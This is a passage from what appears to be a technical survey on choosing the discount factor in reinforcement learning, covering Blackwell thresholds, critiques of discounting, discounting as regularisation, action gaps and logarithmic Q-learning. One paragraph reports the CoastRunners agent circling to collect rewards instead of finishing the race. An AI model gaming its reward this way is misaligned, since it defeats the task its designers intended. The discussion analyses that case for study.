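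Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint marked as work in progress, considers an agent that can either stay where it is and earn a small reward ε on every step, or walk H steps to a place where it will earn 1 on every step from then on. Walking is better only if γ^H is greater than ε, so γ must exceed the H-th root of ε. For ε = 0.1, this threshold is 0.794 at a distance of 10 steps, 0.962 at 60 and 0.998 at 1,000. A designer who knows the distance and both rewards can choose a sufficient γ. Denis proves that knowing only two of the three is not enough in problems of this kind, because whatever γ the designer fixes, some problem that fits the known facts needs a higher one.

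The threshold also moves towards 1 when the two rewards are closer in size. If the corridor's left reward were 9 instead of 1, the threshold from the start would be 0.9^(1/55) ≈ 0.998, with every distance unchanged. A wrong turn would matter less, though, because the agent would lose 1 unit of reward instead of 9.

Setting γ extremely close to 1 as a precaution is risky because, according to Naik and colleagues, most algorithms that learn discounted values become increasingly unstable as γ approaches 1. A γ only slightly above the threshold is also risky, because the competing plans then have almost the same value. At γ = 0.96, for example, the corridor's action gap at the start (the difference in value between the best action and the next best) is only 0.05. A learner with errors of that size may turn left and give up 9 in total reward. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular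 and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) similarly notes that raising γ towards 1 works best when action gaps are large.

Denis tested how a small gap between γ and the threshold affects learning, using a problem with a threshold of about 0.847. He used delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that guarantees values within a chosen tolerance of the best with high probability. With γ less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the threshold, all five runs ended with a policy that took the small nearby reward, after about 26 billion steps each. With γ = 0.85, all five runs found the better policy, after about 100 billion steps each. The higher γ is the likely reason, since the second set used a looser tolerance, which should have made success harder. The evidence is limited to one small problem with five runs per setting. Denis also reports that the second discount is about 0.015 above the threshold, which is inconsistent with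 a value of 0.85.

### Whether the discount belongs in the objective

Researchers in robot planning often see no need for a discount. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, argue that a planner should minimise "truecost", a physical or monetary cost such as time, energy or money. They call discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" for keeping infinite sums finite, and prove that it can make a planner miss a goal it could reach. They consider even a γ close to 1 a heuristic, because it only makes this failure less likely. They also object to rewards that a designer adjusts until the robot behaves as intended.

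Georgiev and colleagues offer two other ways to keep the total finite. The planner can stop adding up costs once the robot reaches the goal, or it can minimise the average cost per step. In the corridor, these would favour different directions. In a single run, going right to the door gives a reward of 10, while going left gives 1. But if the agent returns to the start after every reward and the key returns to its place, twelve trips to the left take the same 60 steps as one trip to the door and give a total reward of 12. The average reward per step is then 0.2 for going left and 0.167 for going right. Going left is also better at every discount factor in this repeated task, because its rewards come earlier. Georgiev and colleagues derive the conditions under which a single run and an endlessly repeated one have the same optimal policy, and show that a bonus for reaching the goal can sometimes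 make the two policies match. A designer who drops the discount therefore still has to decide whether the task is one run or many.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, treat the discount as encoding the agent's preference about time, and say it can also model an unknown time of termination. In their example, an agent on a grid must commit to one of six final cells, whose average payoffs from nearest to farthest are 20, 35, 25, 20, 45 and 35. An agent that maximises its expected payoff picks the fifth cell without discounting, the second with γ = 0.8, and the first under hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after t steps a weight of 1/(1+t). The grid doesn't determine which choice is correct, so the person for whom the agent acts has to decide.

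Moghimi and colleagues argue that the usual discount is too simple to capture real preferences. Someone may prefer $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow, but also prefer $1.10 in 366 days to $1 in 365. A constant γ rules out this combination because it penalises one day's delay equally whenever the delay occurs. Hyperbolic discounting allows it, but the policy then has to change with time. They list Pitis (2019) among the works that instead let the discount depend on the state.

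The two positions partly agree. Georgiev and colleagues concede that discounting may be fine in highly unpredictable settings such as financial markets. Profit in present-day money also counts as a cost in their sense, and calculating it requires a discount. Their criticism applies mainly to a γ that represents no rate, risk or preference, which a defender of time preferences has no reason to want either. For a robot that has to reach a door, the case for leaving the discount out of the objective seems strong, because the designer can state the costs of time and energy directly.

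The remaining disagreement is about whether some preferences that people do hold are acceptable, and measuring a task cannot settle it. Denis cites the economic principle of anonymity, under which two streams of reward are equally good if they contain the same rewards in a different order. Only γ = 1 satisfies it. He asks whether it is ethical to discount the value of a clean environment. He also doubts that arguments for discounting based on interest and inflation, which may suit people with finite lives, apply to agents with no final step.

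It can also be hard to tell whether the reward or the discount factor is at fault. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, an agent trained by OpenAI drove in circles collecting rewards and never finished the race. OpenAI attributed this to a faulty reward function, while Denis suggests that it can also be attributed to too low a discount factor. His explanation works only if finishing the race brings more reward in the long run than circling does, in which case a higher γ would correct the behaviour. If circling brings more, a higher γ would only increase the advantage of circling, and the designer would have to change the reward.

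## Why training often uses a lower discount than the task

Most learners must estimate their environment from limited data. In that case, training with a lower discount factor can produce a policy that scores better even when it is evaluated with the task's discount factor. Jiang and colleagues explain this in terms of overfitting, in which a method fits the noise in its data so closely that it performs worse in the real environment.

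Suppose an action leads to a good state half the time, and the data contain only two attempts at it. There is a one-in-four chance that both attempts succeeded, in which case the estimated model assigns success a probability of 1. This error can't affect the choice of a planner with γ = 0, which considers only the immediate reward, but a planner with a long horizon may base its whole plan on the error.

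### How γ limits the candidate policies

Jiang and colleagues keep the states, actions and rewards fixed and let the transition probabilities vary. For each γ, they count the policies that are optimal under at least one choice of transition probabilities. They make three claims about this count in their first theorem.

- At γ = 0 the count is one, provided that every state has a single action with the highest immediate reward.
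- The count never falls as γ rises, because every policy that is a candidate at a lower γ remains one at a higher γ.
- If some state cannot give the maximum reward, the count reaches at least |A|^(|S|−2) for some γ below 1, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states.

The middle claim is proved by slowing the environment down. If a policy is optimal in some environment at γ = 0.9, the environment can be changed so that every action leaves the agent in its current state with probability 0.909. At γ = 0.99, every policy in the slower environment has exactly ten times its original value at γ = 0.9, so the ranking of policies is unchanged and the same policy is optimal.

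For the last claim, Jiang and colleagues pick almost any policy and build an environment that favours it. Following the policy leads to a state that gives the maximum reward forever, and any other action leads to a state that gives less forever. With γ close enough to 1, this permanent difference outweighs any immediate reward. They say this covers "almost all" of the possible policies, which overstates the result for small problems. With 10 states and 2 actions, the theorem guarantees 256 candidates out of 1,024.

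With a shorter horizon, errors in the estimated transitions can therefore lead the planner to fewer different policies. This protection is weaker when rewards are sparse. In the corridor, nearly every move gives a reward of 0, so at γ = 0 most actions tie and a huge number of policies are optimal.

### The two sources of loss

The second theorem bounds the planning loss. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and a maximum Rmax, that the planner knows them, and that the data contain n samples of every action in every state. With probability at least 1−δ,

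loss ≤ Rmax · (γ_task − γ) / [(1−γ_task)(1−γ)] + [2Rmax / (1−γ)²] · √[ ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n ]

Here γ is the training discount and |Π| is the number of candidate policies at that γ.

The term before the plus sign bounds the loss from short-sightedness. It equals Rmax times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γ_task) and 1/(1−γ), so it falls to zero as γ rises to the task discount. With a task discount of 0.99 and a training discount of 0.9, the horizons are 100 and 10 steps, so this term allows a loss of 90 times the largest reward, when the highest possible return is only 100 times that reward.

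This is a worst case, and the actual loss can be far smaller. In the corridor, where the largest reward is 10, the short-sightedness term allows a loss of 900 for these discounts, but the actual loss is at most 5.67.

The term after the plus sign is the loss from estimation error, which rises with γ and shrinks with more data. One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects the size of the values, which can reach Rmax/(1−γ). The other arises because model errors accumulate over the steps of a plan. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the product of the two factors by 100.

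Jiang and colleagues present the number of policies as the new element in their bound, but in a small problem it matters less than these factors. With 10 states, 2 actions and 95% confidence, reducing the number of policies from 1,024 to 1 lowers the estimation term by only about 30%.

For the same problem, with the count held at 1,024 and Rmax = 1, the bound is lowest at γ ≈ 0.67 with 1,000 samples of each action in each state and at γ ≈ 0.97 with 100,000. Under this calculation, the best effective horizon grows with the square root of the number of samples. The bound explains why the best γ should rise with more data, but even at these values of γ it allows losses of about 98.5 and 85, respectively, out of a possible 100, so it is too loose for choosing γ in practice.

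A third theorem drops the assumption that the planner knows the rewards. It replaces the count with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the values of the available policies can match random noise. In simulations on 10,000 random problems, this measure rose with γ, but Jiang and colleagues leave it to future work to prove that it must.

### Tests on random problems

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states, 2 actions and a task discount of 0.99. Each action could lead to 5 of the 10 states, with random probabilities, and the average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. For every problem, they generated 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories of 10 random actions. They then estimated a model from each data set, planned with training discounts from 0 to 0.99, and scored the resulting policies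 in the true problem.

The best training discount, averaged over problems and data sets, stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, far below the task's 0.99. It rose with the amount of data, both on average and within almost every individual problem. As γ rose, policies kept improving when evaluated in the estimated model, but in the true problem they improved only up to an intermediate γ and then got worse, which is the usual pattern of overfitting.

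The data sets ranged from 50 to 500 transitions for 20 state-action pairs, so the planners had little information. The problems also favoured short horizons, because with so many random transitions the agent moves among the states within a few steps whatever it does, and few actions matter much later.

The corridor differs in both respects. Its transitions are deterministic, so the agent can estimate an exact model by trying each move once. After that, lowering γ has no statistical benefit, and if γ falls below about 0.959, the agent no longer reaches the door.

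Search depth can have a similar effect even when the planner has an accurate simulator. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, on a rock-sampling task with episodes of hundreds of steps. They tried depths up to 20 steps and gave the search 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated trajectories per decision. With each number of trajectories, an intermediate depth scored best, and the best depth grew as the number increased. A deeper search spreads the same number of trajectories over many more possible futures, so its estimates are less reliable.

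Jiang and colleagues propose using cross-validation to choose γ when the true problem is unknown. The designer uses part of the data to plan a policy for each of several discounts, then estimates a model from the rest and scores each policy in it at the task discount. With the data split into three parts, this came close to the best fixed γ at every data size. But the method is biased, because a small validation set can make the environment look less random than it is, and a myopic policy may do well there for that reason alone.

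### A lower discount as a penalty on large values

Many learners never build a model. Temporal-difference learning instead adjusts its value estimates after each step, using the reward it received and its own estimate for the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that lowering γ in this rule is equivalent to keeping the task discount and making three other changes. The proof takes γ/γ_task out of the bracket:

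r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γ_task) · [ (γ_task/γ)·r + γ_task·V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_task − γ)/γ)·V(s) ]

The right-hand side is an update at the task discount, with a smaller learning rate, larger rewards and an extra term that pulls V(s) towards zero. The extra term is equivalent to a penalty of λV(s)², where λ = (γ_task − γ)/(2γ). For a task discount of 0.99 and a training discount of 0.9, the learning rate falls by about 9%, the rewards grow by 10% and λ is 0.05.

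Penalties of this kind, known as regularisation, are a standard defence against overfitting. They make a learner less likely to assign a state a high value from a few lucky samples. They also reduce correct values, and the reduction compounds because the learner calculates each state's value from the next state's value. In the corridor, the door is worth 5.53 from the start at γ = 0.99. Lowering γ to 0.9 divides this value by 1.1 for each of 59 steps, leaving 0.020.

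Amit and colleagues tested when the penalty helps by averaging results over 1,000 random problems on a four-by-four grid, with a task discount of 0.99. They found larger benefits under three conditions.

- **Little data.** A lower γ clearly improved the value estimates when there were few trajectories. With LSTD, a method that solves for the values directly, regularisation helped at every data size tested.
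- **Even coverage.** The benefit was greater when the samples were spread evenly over the states.
- **Slow mixing.** The benefit was also greater when the process took many steps to lose the influence of its starting state. A short data set then represents the whole environment poorly, so the estimates are noisier.

According to Amit and colleagues, Kakade (2001) showed that a lower discount distorts the average-reward objective less when mixing is fast. Combined with the result on mixing, this means that slow mixing can increase both the benefit of a lower γ and the distortion it causes. Amit and colleagues' test used only two trajectories of 50 steps, so it favoured methods that reduce noise.

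In the grid experiments, penalizing the squared parameters while keeping γ at the task discount worked about as well as lowering γ. A designer may therefore be able to control overfitting without shortening the horizon, which matters for tasks with distant rewards. In one test, combining the two methods worked considerably better than using either alone.

Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots with TD3, a deep learning algorithm for continuous movements, and scored them on undiscounted reward. They trained for at most 200,000 steps and repeated each setting 20 times. With 200,000 steps, a γ of around 0.99 worked best, and with fewer steps, lower values generally did better. The results varied widely between robots, and sometimes the penalty on parameters gave the larger gain. Amit and colleagues therefore recommend testing several discounts for each environment and amount of data.

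### Regularisation that ignores how much the learner knows

A single discount applies to every action, whether the learner has seen it once or a thousand times. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues argue in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (2023) that this makes it a poor regulariser when the data are uneven. Their extended version, *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (2024), gives the full argument.

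The central theorem is that planning with a discount of (1−ε)·γ_task gives the same optimal policy as keeping the task discount, γ_task, and changing the model so that each step has probability ε of going to a random state. That state is drawn from a fixed distribution, the same for all states and actions. The random transitions therefore add the same amount to the value of every action and don't affect which is best, which leaves the original model with the lower discount. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9, for example, gives the same optimal policy as assuming that about one step in eleven goes to a random state.

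Training with a lower discount is like adding imaginary observations to the data. The number of imaginary observations for each state-action pair is (γ_task − γ)/γ times the number of real ones. In the example, 10 real observations get 1 imaginary one and 1,000 get 100, so the imaginary data always make up one eleventh of the total. An ordinary statistical prior would instead add a fixed number of imaginary observations, whose influence fades as real data accumulate.

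Rathnam and colleagues describe this as stronger regularisation where there is more data. The number of imaginary observations does grow with the amount of real data, but their share is the same everywhere, when it should be smaller for actions the learner knows well. Amit and colleagues made a similar point about their penalty, which has less weight in states that appear less often in the data.

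As a remedy, Rathnam and colleagues calculate a separate ε for each state-action pair, chosen to minimise the expected squared error of the estimated transition probabilities. This ε falls as observations accumulate and is zero for deterministic transitions. Every move in the corridor is deterministic, so this method would apply no regularisation there, whereas using a discount of 0.9 amounts to treating one step in eleven as random. The formula requires the true transition probabilities, so in practice the learner has to substitute its own estimates.

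Rathnam and colleagues (2023), whose examples include a cancer simulator, report that the separate settings gave lower losses than one global setting in their model-based tests. Their model-free versions did worse than even a fixed global setting, so the remedy does not yet carry over to the most common deep reinforcement learning methods. The problem matters in practice because, as they note, designers in mobile health, medicine and education often use a reduced or zero discount factor when data are scarce.

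### Errors that more data would not remove

Some errors come from how a learner represents the problem. If a compact formula cannot express the correct values, for instance, collecting more data will not remove the error. Jiang and colleagues credit Petrik and Scherrer's *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (2009) with first showing that a short horizon can reduce the loss from such approximation errors. According to Amit and colleagues, the advice to shorten the horizon applies when the approximation error is large.

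Errors in applying the Bellman equation can make a lower training discount useful, for a reason similar to the one for estimation error. If each application introduces an error of up to e, the errors can add up to e + γe + γ²e + …, or e/(1−γ). This is 10e at γ = 0.9 and 100e at γ = 0.99. Lowering γ reduces the possible accumulation but makes the agent more short-sighted, so it helps only if the benefit of less accumulated error is larger than the harm from short-sightedness. In that case, the best training discount can stay below the task discount even with unlimited data.

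A related difficulty arises when an agent receives an observation, such as a noisy sensor reading, instead of the full state. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) study this case in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*. They evaluate policies at the problem's Blackwell discount factor and split the planning loss into bias from the short horizon and variance from the inaccurate model.

Their bounds on both parts depend on how much the agent's choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state and how much the optimal value differs between states. If actions have no effect on later states, an agent with γ = 0 loses nothing. Both quantities are large in the corridor, so the bounds give little reason to expect a short horizon to be safe there.

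Lefebvre and Durand tested the effect of missing information by generating 10,000 random problems with 10 states and merging the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 observations. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall with the number of observations. With a single observation, γ = 0 was always enough.

That last result holds because merging the states left only one, so no action can affect the future. An agent that observes nothing can still face a long-term choice if it always starts from the same place. For example, the corridor controller that cannot tell the squares apart still needs γ above about 0.959 to prefer the door. Partial observability therefore lowers the required discount in some problems but leaves it unchanged in others.

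Lefebvre and Durand also trained PPO to balance a pole on a moving cart, with five discounts from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. They trained ten agents for each combination and tested each agent on 100 new episodes. Without noise, the highest discount gave the best results. With moderate noise, some lower discounts did better, and with heavy noise no discount worked. The result with moderate noise supports their argument, but one control task with a few discount values can't show how general the effect is.

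### Instability in deep learning

Deep reinforcement learning adds another reason to lower γ. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so an update that raises the current state's value usually changes the next state's value too. The training target includes the next state's value, so the target moves with each update.

Suppose each increase of 1 in the current state's estimate raises the next state's estimate by 1.02. At γ = 0.9, the target rises by 0.918, so the gap between estimate and target shrinks. At γ = 0.99, the target rises by 1.0098, so the gap widens, and repeated updates can drive the estimates further from the correct values.

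In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) showed how the two effects of γ can combine. They trained agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with discounts from 0.9 to 1, and scored them on undiscounted reward. Performance peaked near γ = 0.99, although in theory it should have kept improving as γ approached 1. They attributed the decline below 0.99 to short-sightedness and the decline above it to unstable learning. They therefore kept the lower discount and learned a substitute reward.

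The peak at 0.99 comes from tests on one robot with the algorithms of the time. Tessler and Mannor note that its position depends on both the environment and the algorithm, so it does not establish a general upper limit for γ.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent test, in which agents adjust the settings of a genetic algorithm while it runs. The algorithm searches for a hidden string of n bits by generating and selecting variations, and the agent repeatedly chooses how many variations to try. The agent's reward is the improvement in the best string minus the number of evaluations used. Researchers already know a good policy for this problem from theory, so they can compare the learned policies with it.

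A version of the theoretical policy takes about 67 steps on 50-bit strings and about 150 on 100-bit strings, while the common setting of γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suspected that the discount gave too little weight to the later steps of longer episodes. They tested five discounts with PPO and with DDQN, a deep version of Q-learning, on strings of 50 to 300 bits.

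The table gives the average number of evaluations per bit used by the best policy from training, for 300 bits, so lower is better. The theoretical policy needs 6.28 and the best possible policy 5.75. "Shifted" means the designers subtracted a constant, calculated from early rewards, from every reward to encourage exploration. "Scaled" means they divided the rewards by n.

| γ | DDQN, plain reward | DDQN, shifted reward | PPO, plain reward | PPO, scaled reward |
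|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.21 | 7.26 | 8.51 | 8.12 |
| 0.99 | 8.62 | 5.99 | 8.53 | 8.04 |
| 0.995 | 7.20 | 6.19 | 8.40 | 7.84 |
| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 6.37 | 8.40 | 8.08 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 6.28 | 8.49 | 8.19 |

With the plain reward, DDQN did much better at high discount factors and beat the theoretical policy at γ = 0.9998 and γ = 1. Nguyen and colleagues also scored the whole course of training, where lower is again better. This score improved from 6.51 at γ = 0.99 to 4.33 at γ = 1, although they still describe undiscounted learning as fairly unstable.

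With the shifted reward, the best discount was 0.99. Raising γ to 1 made the final policy slightly worse and the training score much worse, from 3.29 to 6.68. This is likely because the constant adds up over the horizon. If each reward falls by b, values in a long episode fall by up to b/(1−γ), which is 100b at γ = 0.99 and 5,000b at γ = 0.9998. Nguyen and colleagues expected this to make the network's updates explode. The updates became very large early in training but then levelled off. They were about as large at 0.99, where learning went well, so their size alone doesn't explain the difference.

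PPO gained little from a higher discount at 300 bits, but with scaled rewards it improved on smaller problems, from 5.55 at γ = 0.9 to 5.02 at γ = 1 for 50 bits. PPO learns from the returns of sampled episodes, which vary more when distant rewards keep their full weight. For 100 bits, the variance of the returns stayed around 20 at γ = 0.99 but grew exponentially with episode length at γ = 1. An automated search over PPO's settings, including discounts from 0.8 to 1, selected γ = 0.986. These settings made training steadier, but for 100 bits or more they produced no better policies than the defaults.

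The DDQN results support the idea that a short horizon can hold learning back, but they also show that the horizon doesn't have to cover the whole episode. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 500 bits, where episodes last roughly 400 steps or more. DDQN needed 6.22 evaluations per bit with the shifted reward and γ = 0.99, compared with 6.24 with the plain reward and γ = 1. At 1,000 bits the figures were 6.49 and 6.72, and at 2,000 bits they were 6.66 and 7.19. The agent earns rewards throughout the episode in this task, so it can still get useful information about each choice with a horizon of 100 steps. The corridor has no rewards on the way to the door.

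## What a low discount does to the pursuit of distant subgoals

When no reward comes before a distant goal, a low training discount can keep an agent from pursuing its subgoal in two ways. It can change the optimal policy, so that even a perfect learner ignores the subgoal. In the corridor, this happens below γ ≈ 0.959, where the best plan is to go left and never fetch the key. A low discount can also leave the optimal policy unchanged but make the values of good and bad actions so close, far from the reward, that a real learner can't tell them apart.

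Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, study two effects of the discount factor separately. Their "metric gap" is the performance lost because the optimal policy for the training objective is not the best one for the real objective. Their "optimization effects" concern how hard it is to find the optimal policy for the training objective. More data or a better algorithm can help when that policy is hard to find because the signal is faint, but if the optimum itself has changed, they only bring the agent closer to the wrong policy. A designer can tell the two effects apart by solving a small version of the problem exactly at the training discount. If the exact solution skips the subgoal, the problem lies in the training objective rather than the learning algorithm.

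### When the optimal policy skips the subgoal

A preference for near rewards does lasting harm only if taking them puts the distant one out of reach, as in the corridor, where the left reward ends the episode. If neither reward ended the episode, an agent with γ = 0.9 would collect the left reward after 5 steps and then, with no nearer reward left, walk 65 steps to the door by way of the key. It would have both rewards after 70 steps, while an agent that visited the door first would need 125. But if the door locked for good after 65 steps, the γ = 0.9 agent would arrive too late to collect the reward of 10.

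A time limit can also favour a low discount. Van Seijen and colleagues built small grid tasks in which an agent has 12 steps to collect positive objects and avoid negative ones. In one task, the agent has to accept a small penalty to reach a large reward later, and high discounts do best. In another, an agent following the optimal policy for a high discount goes to the large object first and runs out of time to reach the small one. At a low discount, the agent takes the small object on the way and collects everything.

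Georgiev and colleagues show that discounting can make an agent fail to reach a goal even when no other reward competes with it. In their example, a cost-minimising agent starts at position 0 on a line of positions numbered 0 to 5, and the goal is position 5. The agent moves one position left or right at each step, except that moving left from 0 leaves it at 0. A step from position x costs x + 1, and there are no further costs once the agent reaches the goal.

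Walking to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Pushing against the left end costs 1 per step forever, so its total cost is infinite, but discounting reduces it to 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 10, while the walk to the goal has a discounted cost of 11.43, so the optimal policy stays at position 0. At γ = 0.95 the figures are 20 and 13.11, and the agent walks to the goal. The optimal policy switches at γ ≈ 0.916. At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10 steps, twice the five-step distance to the goal, so a horizon longer than the distance doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach the goal.

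Their general result needs three conditions:

- every step short of the goal has a positive cost;
- some policy reaches the goal at a finite total cost;
- some other policy leads into a loop that avoids the goal.

For any such problem, we can choose step costs and a discount so that the discounted optimum never reaches the goal. In the proof, one round of a loop takes N steps and has a discounted cost of c, so repeating the loop forever costs c/(1−γ^N). The agent misses the goal whenever repeating some loop forever costs less than the cheapest discounted route to the goal.

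This is an existence result, so it does not mean every discount below 1 is dangerous. If all steps cost the same, for example, a route that ends always has a lower discounted cost than one that goes on forever, and the agent reaches the goal at any γ. The failure requires a route that costs more per step than the loop. Suppose a robot uses one unit of energy per step standing still and two units per step driving. If it minimises discounted energy, it will stand still forever when the drive takes longer than the half-life of its discount. For a 60-step drive, this happens at any γ below about 0.9885.

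Step penalties have a similar effect in the corridor, because the agent incurs them from the first step but receives the reward only at the end. If the left reward is removed and standing still carries no penalty, then with no discount, fetching the key and opening the door is worthwhile when the penalty per step is less than 10/60, or about 0.167. This limit falls to 0.122 at γ = 0.99 and to 0.002 at γ = 0.9. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, an agent with γ = 0.9 would therefore never move, although the walk would earn it an undiscounted total of 9.40.

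### A bias towards haste

Discounting can also make an agent take a bad route to the right reward. Suppose the corridor has a side passage that leads to the door's reward in 20 steps and doesn't require the key. Half the time, the passage collapses before the agent gets through, and the episode ends with no reward. The main route takes 60 steps and always succeeds.

| γ | Left reward | Side passage | Main route | Best plan |
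|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.522 | 0.228 | 0.001 | Left |
| 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.675 | 0.020 | Side passage |
| 0.98 | 0.922 | 3.41 | 3.04 | Side passage |
| 0.99 | 0.961 | 4.13 | 5.53 | Main route |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | Main route |

The agent prefers the side passage to the main route when γ⁴⁰ is less than 0.5, which means γ is below about 0.983. Below about 0.898, it prefers the left reward to both. Between these two values, it gambles on the side passage and earns an average total reward of 5 instead of 10. A designer who checked only that γ was above the corridor's original threshold of 0.959 could easily miss this.

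The same comparison works for other risks. If the alternative is certain success, the agent accepts any chance of success above γ⁴⁰ to save 40 steps. This threshold is 1.5% at γ = 0.9, 67% at γ = 0.99 and 96% at γ = 0.999. Even at γ = 0.99, the agent would accept almost a one-in-three risk of losing everything to arrive 40 steps earlier.

This behaviour makes sense if γ is read as the chance that the process continues after each step. According to *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009), the agent in effect maximises its probability of reaching the target before failure and before a random deadline. At γ = 0.98, it has a 34% chance of reaching the target before either a collapse or the deadline through the side passage, and a 30% chance of reaching it before the deadline on the main route. The side passage is the correct choice if the process really has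 a one-in-fifty chance of ending at each step. If γ is only a training setting, the agent risks a collapse to avoid a deadline that doesn't exist.

The problem matters most for robots that can fall down stairs or steep slopes. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) studies such traps in cases where reaching the goal matters more than travel time. If the designer penalizes every action and does not discount, the best plan is certain to reach the goal whenever any plan is. A robot stuck at the bottom of a staircase would accumulate penalties forever, so no saving in time could justify the risk of falling. Discounting makes the total penalty finite, so the guarantee no longer holds.

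Some haste is useful when time is short. In a third grid task from van Seijen and colleagues, wind pushes the agent left 40% of the time, whatever it does, so a direct path risks hitting a negative object and a safe path takes longer. With 12 steps available, an intermediate discount works best, but no constant discount gives the best possible result, because the right amount of risk depends on how many steps remain.

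The agent's attitude to risk also affects where it switches from the gamble to the safe route. Moghimi and colleagues model this attitude with the entropic risk measure, −(1/β)·ln E[e^(−βG)], which gives bad returns more weight as β increases. With β = 0.5, this measure lowers the switching point in the side passage example from 0.983 to about 0.965. In their own grid example, hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer payoff, as before, but makes risk-averse agents choose a more distant one. Hyperbolic discounting discounts more steeply over the first few steps and less steeply later, and a risk-averse agent has more reason to wait for a safe payoff.

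### When the signal is too faint to learn

To isolate the problem of learning, remove the left reward and the side passage from the corridor. Walking to the door by way of the key is now optimal at every γ between 0 and 1. From the start, a step to the right leads to the reward on step 60. A step to the left wastes two steps, one out and one back, so the reward comes on step 62. The action gap is therefore

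10γ⁵⁹ − 10γ⁶¹ = 10γ⁵⁹(1 − γ²)

| γ | Action gap 60 steps from the door | Action gap 1 step from the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0038 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.110 | 0.199 |
| 0.999 | 0.019 | 0.020 |

At γ = 0.9, the gap at the start is small because the distant reward is discounted to almost nothing. At γ = 0.999, the reward keeps nearly all its value, but wasting two steps barely reduces it, so the gap is small again. The gap is largest at γ ≈ 0.983, where it is 0.123 and the effective horizon is about 60 steps, the same as the distance to the door. A designer who raises γ to make a distant subgoal easier to learn can therefore raise it too much.

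Accumulated errors also grow with γ. If each application of the Bellman equation adds an error of up to 0.0005, the total error in a value can reach 0.005 at γ = 0.9, 0.05 at γ = 0.99 and 0.5 at γ = 0.999. The error in the difference between two values can be twice as large. Of the three discounts, only 0.99 gives an action gap at the start that is larger than this doubled error.

The action gap disappears at γ = 1, which may help explain some results from Samiei and colleagues. In one of their tasks, an agent had 2,500 steps to reach a goal worth 40 on a grid with 40 lava cells, each with a penalty of 0.1. Effective horizons between 32 and 512 steps worked best, and γ = 1 was among the few settings that did not work well. In their four-room task with a large, time-limited reward, horizons longer than 128 steps did substantially worse. A perfect learner with a longer horizon would still have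 a strong reason to reach that reward in time, so difficulty in learning is a plausible cause. However, Samiei and colleagues did not measure action gaps, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

### Why low discounts make learning harder

Van Seijen and colleagues tested whether small action gaps cause learning to fail at low discounts. They used a chain of 50 states with a terminal state at each end and rewards only at the ends. Going left is optimal at every discount, so the metric gap is zero. The learner updated every action in every state in repeated sweeps, which removed any difficulty with exploration.

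One experiment on a chain of states compared a full table of values with approximations in which 2, 3 or 5 neighbouring states shared parameters. Each approximation could represent the correct values exactly. The table worked at all discounts. With shared parameters, performance dropped sharply once γ fell below a threshold, and the threshold was higher when more states shared parameters. At the lowest discounts, the learner did not recover even after 100,000 sweeps. That was ample time for information about the reward to travel along the chain, so the failure came from the way the approximation was trained.

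They then tried two changes to the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 made every action gap 100 times larger, but the threshold barely changed. Adding 100 to every action value made the gaps much smaller relative to the values, but this also had little effect. They concluded that neither the absolute nor the relative size of the gap was the cause.

If all estimates start at zero, multiplying the rewards by 100 multiplies every later estimate by 100 as well, so the ranking of the actions never changes. The gap of 0.0038 in the corridor would become 0.38, but the errors in the estimates would also grow a hundredfold. A larger reward helps only against errors that don't grow with it, such as sensor noise of a fixed size or rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

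Van Seijen and colleagues' alternative explanation is that a low discount makes the action gaps too unequal between states. At γ = 0.9, the gap one step from the corridor's door is about 500 times the gap at the start. At γ = 0.99 the ratio is 1.8, and at γ = 0.999 it is 1.06. Training usually minimises the average squared error, which may lead to errors of similar size in every state. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 is harmless one step from the door, but at the start it is 26 times the action gap. They present this account of squared error as a possibility that needs more experiments.

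Accumulated errors and noise are more likely causes of the trouble at very high discount factors. Unequal gaps can't explain it, because the gaps there are almost equal.

### Learning on a logarithmic scale

The remedy van Seijen and colleagues propose, logarithmic Q-learning, stores the logarithm of each value in place of the value itself. For rewards that are never negative, the stored number is

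f(x) = c·ln(x + γᵏ) + d

where x is the ordinary value, c and d set the scale and starting point, and k determines how small a value the method can still represent accurately. To update a state, the algorithm converts the stored number for the next state back to an ordinary value, multiplies it by γ and adds the reward. It then takes the logarithm of the result and moves the current state's stored number towards it.

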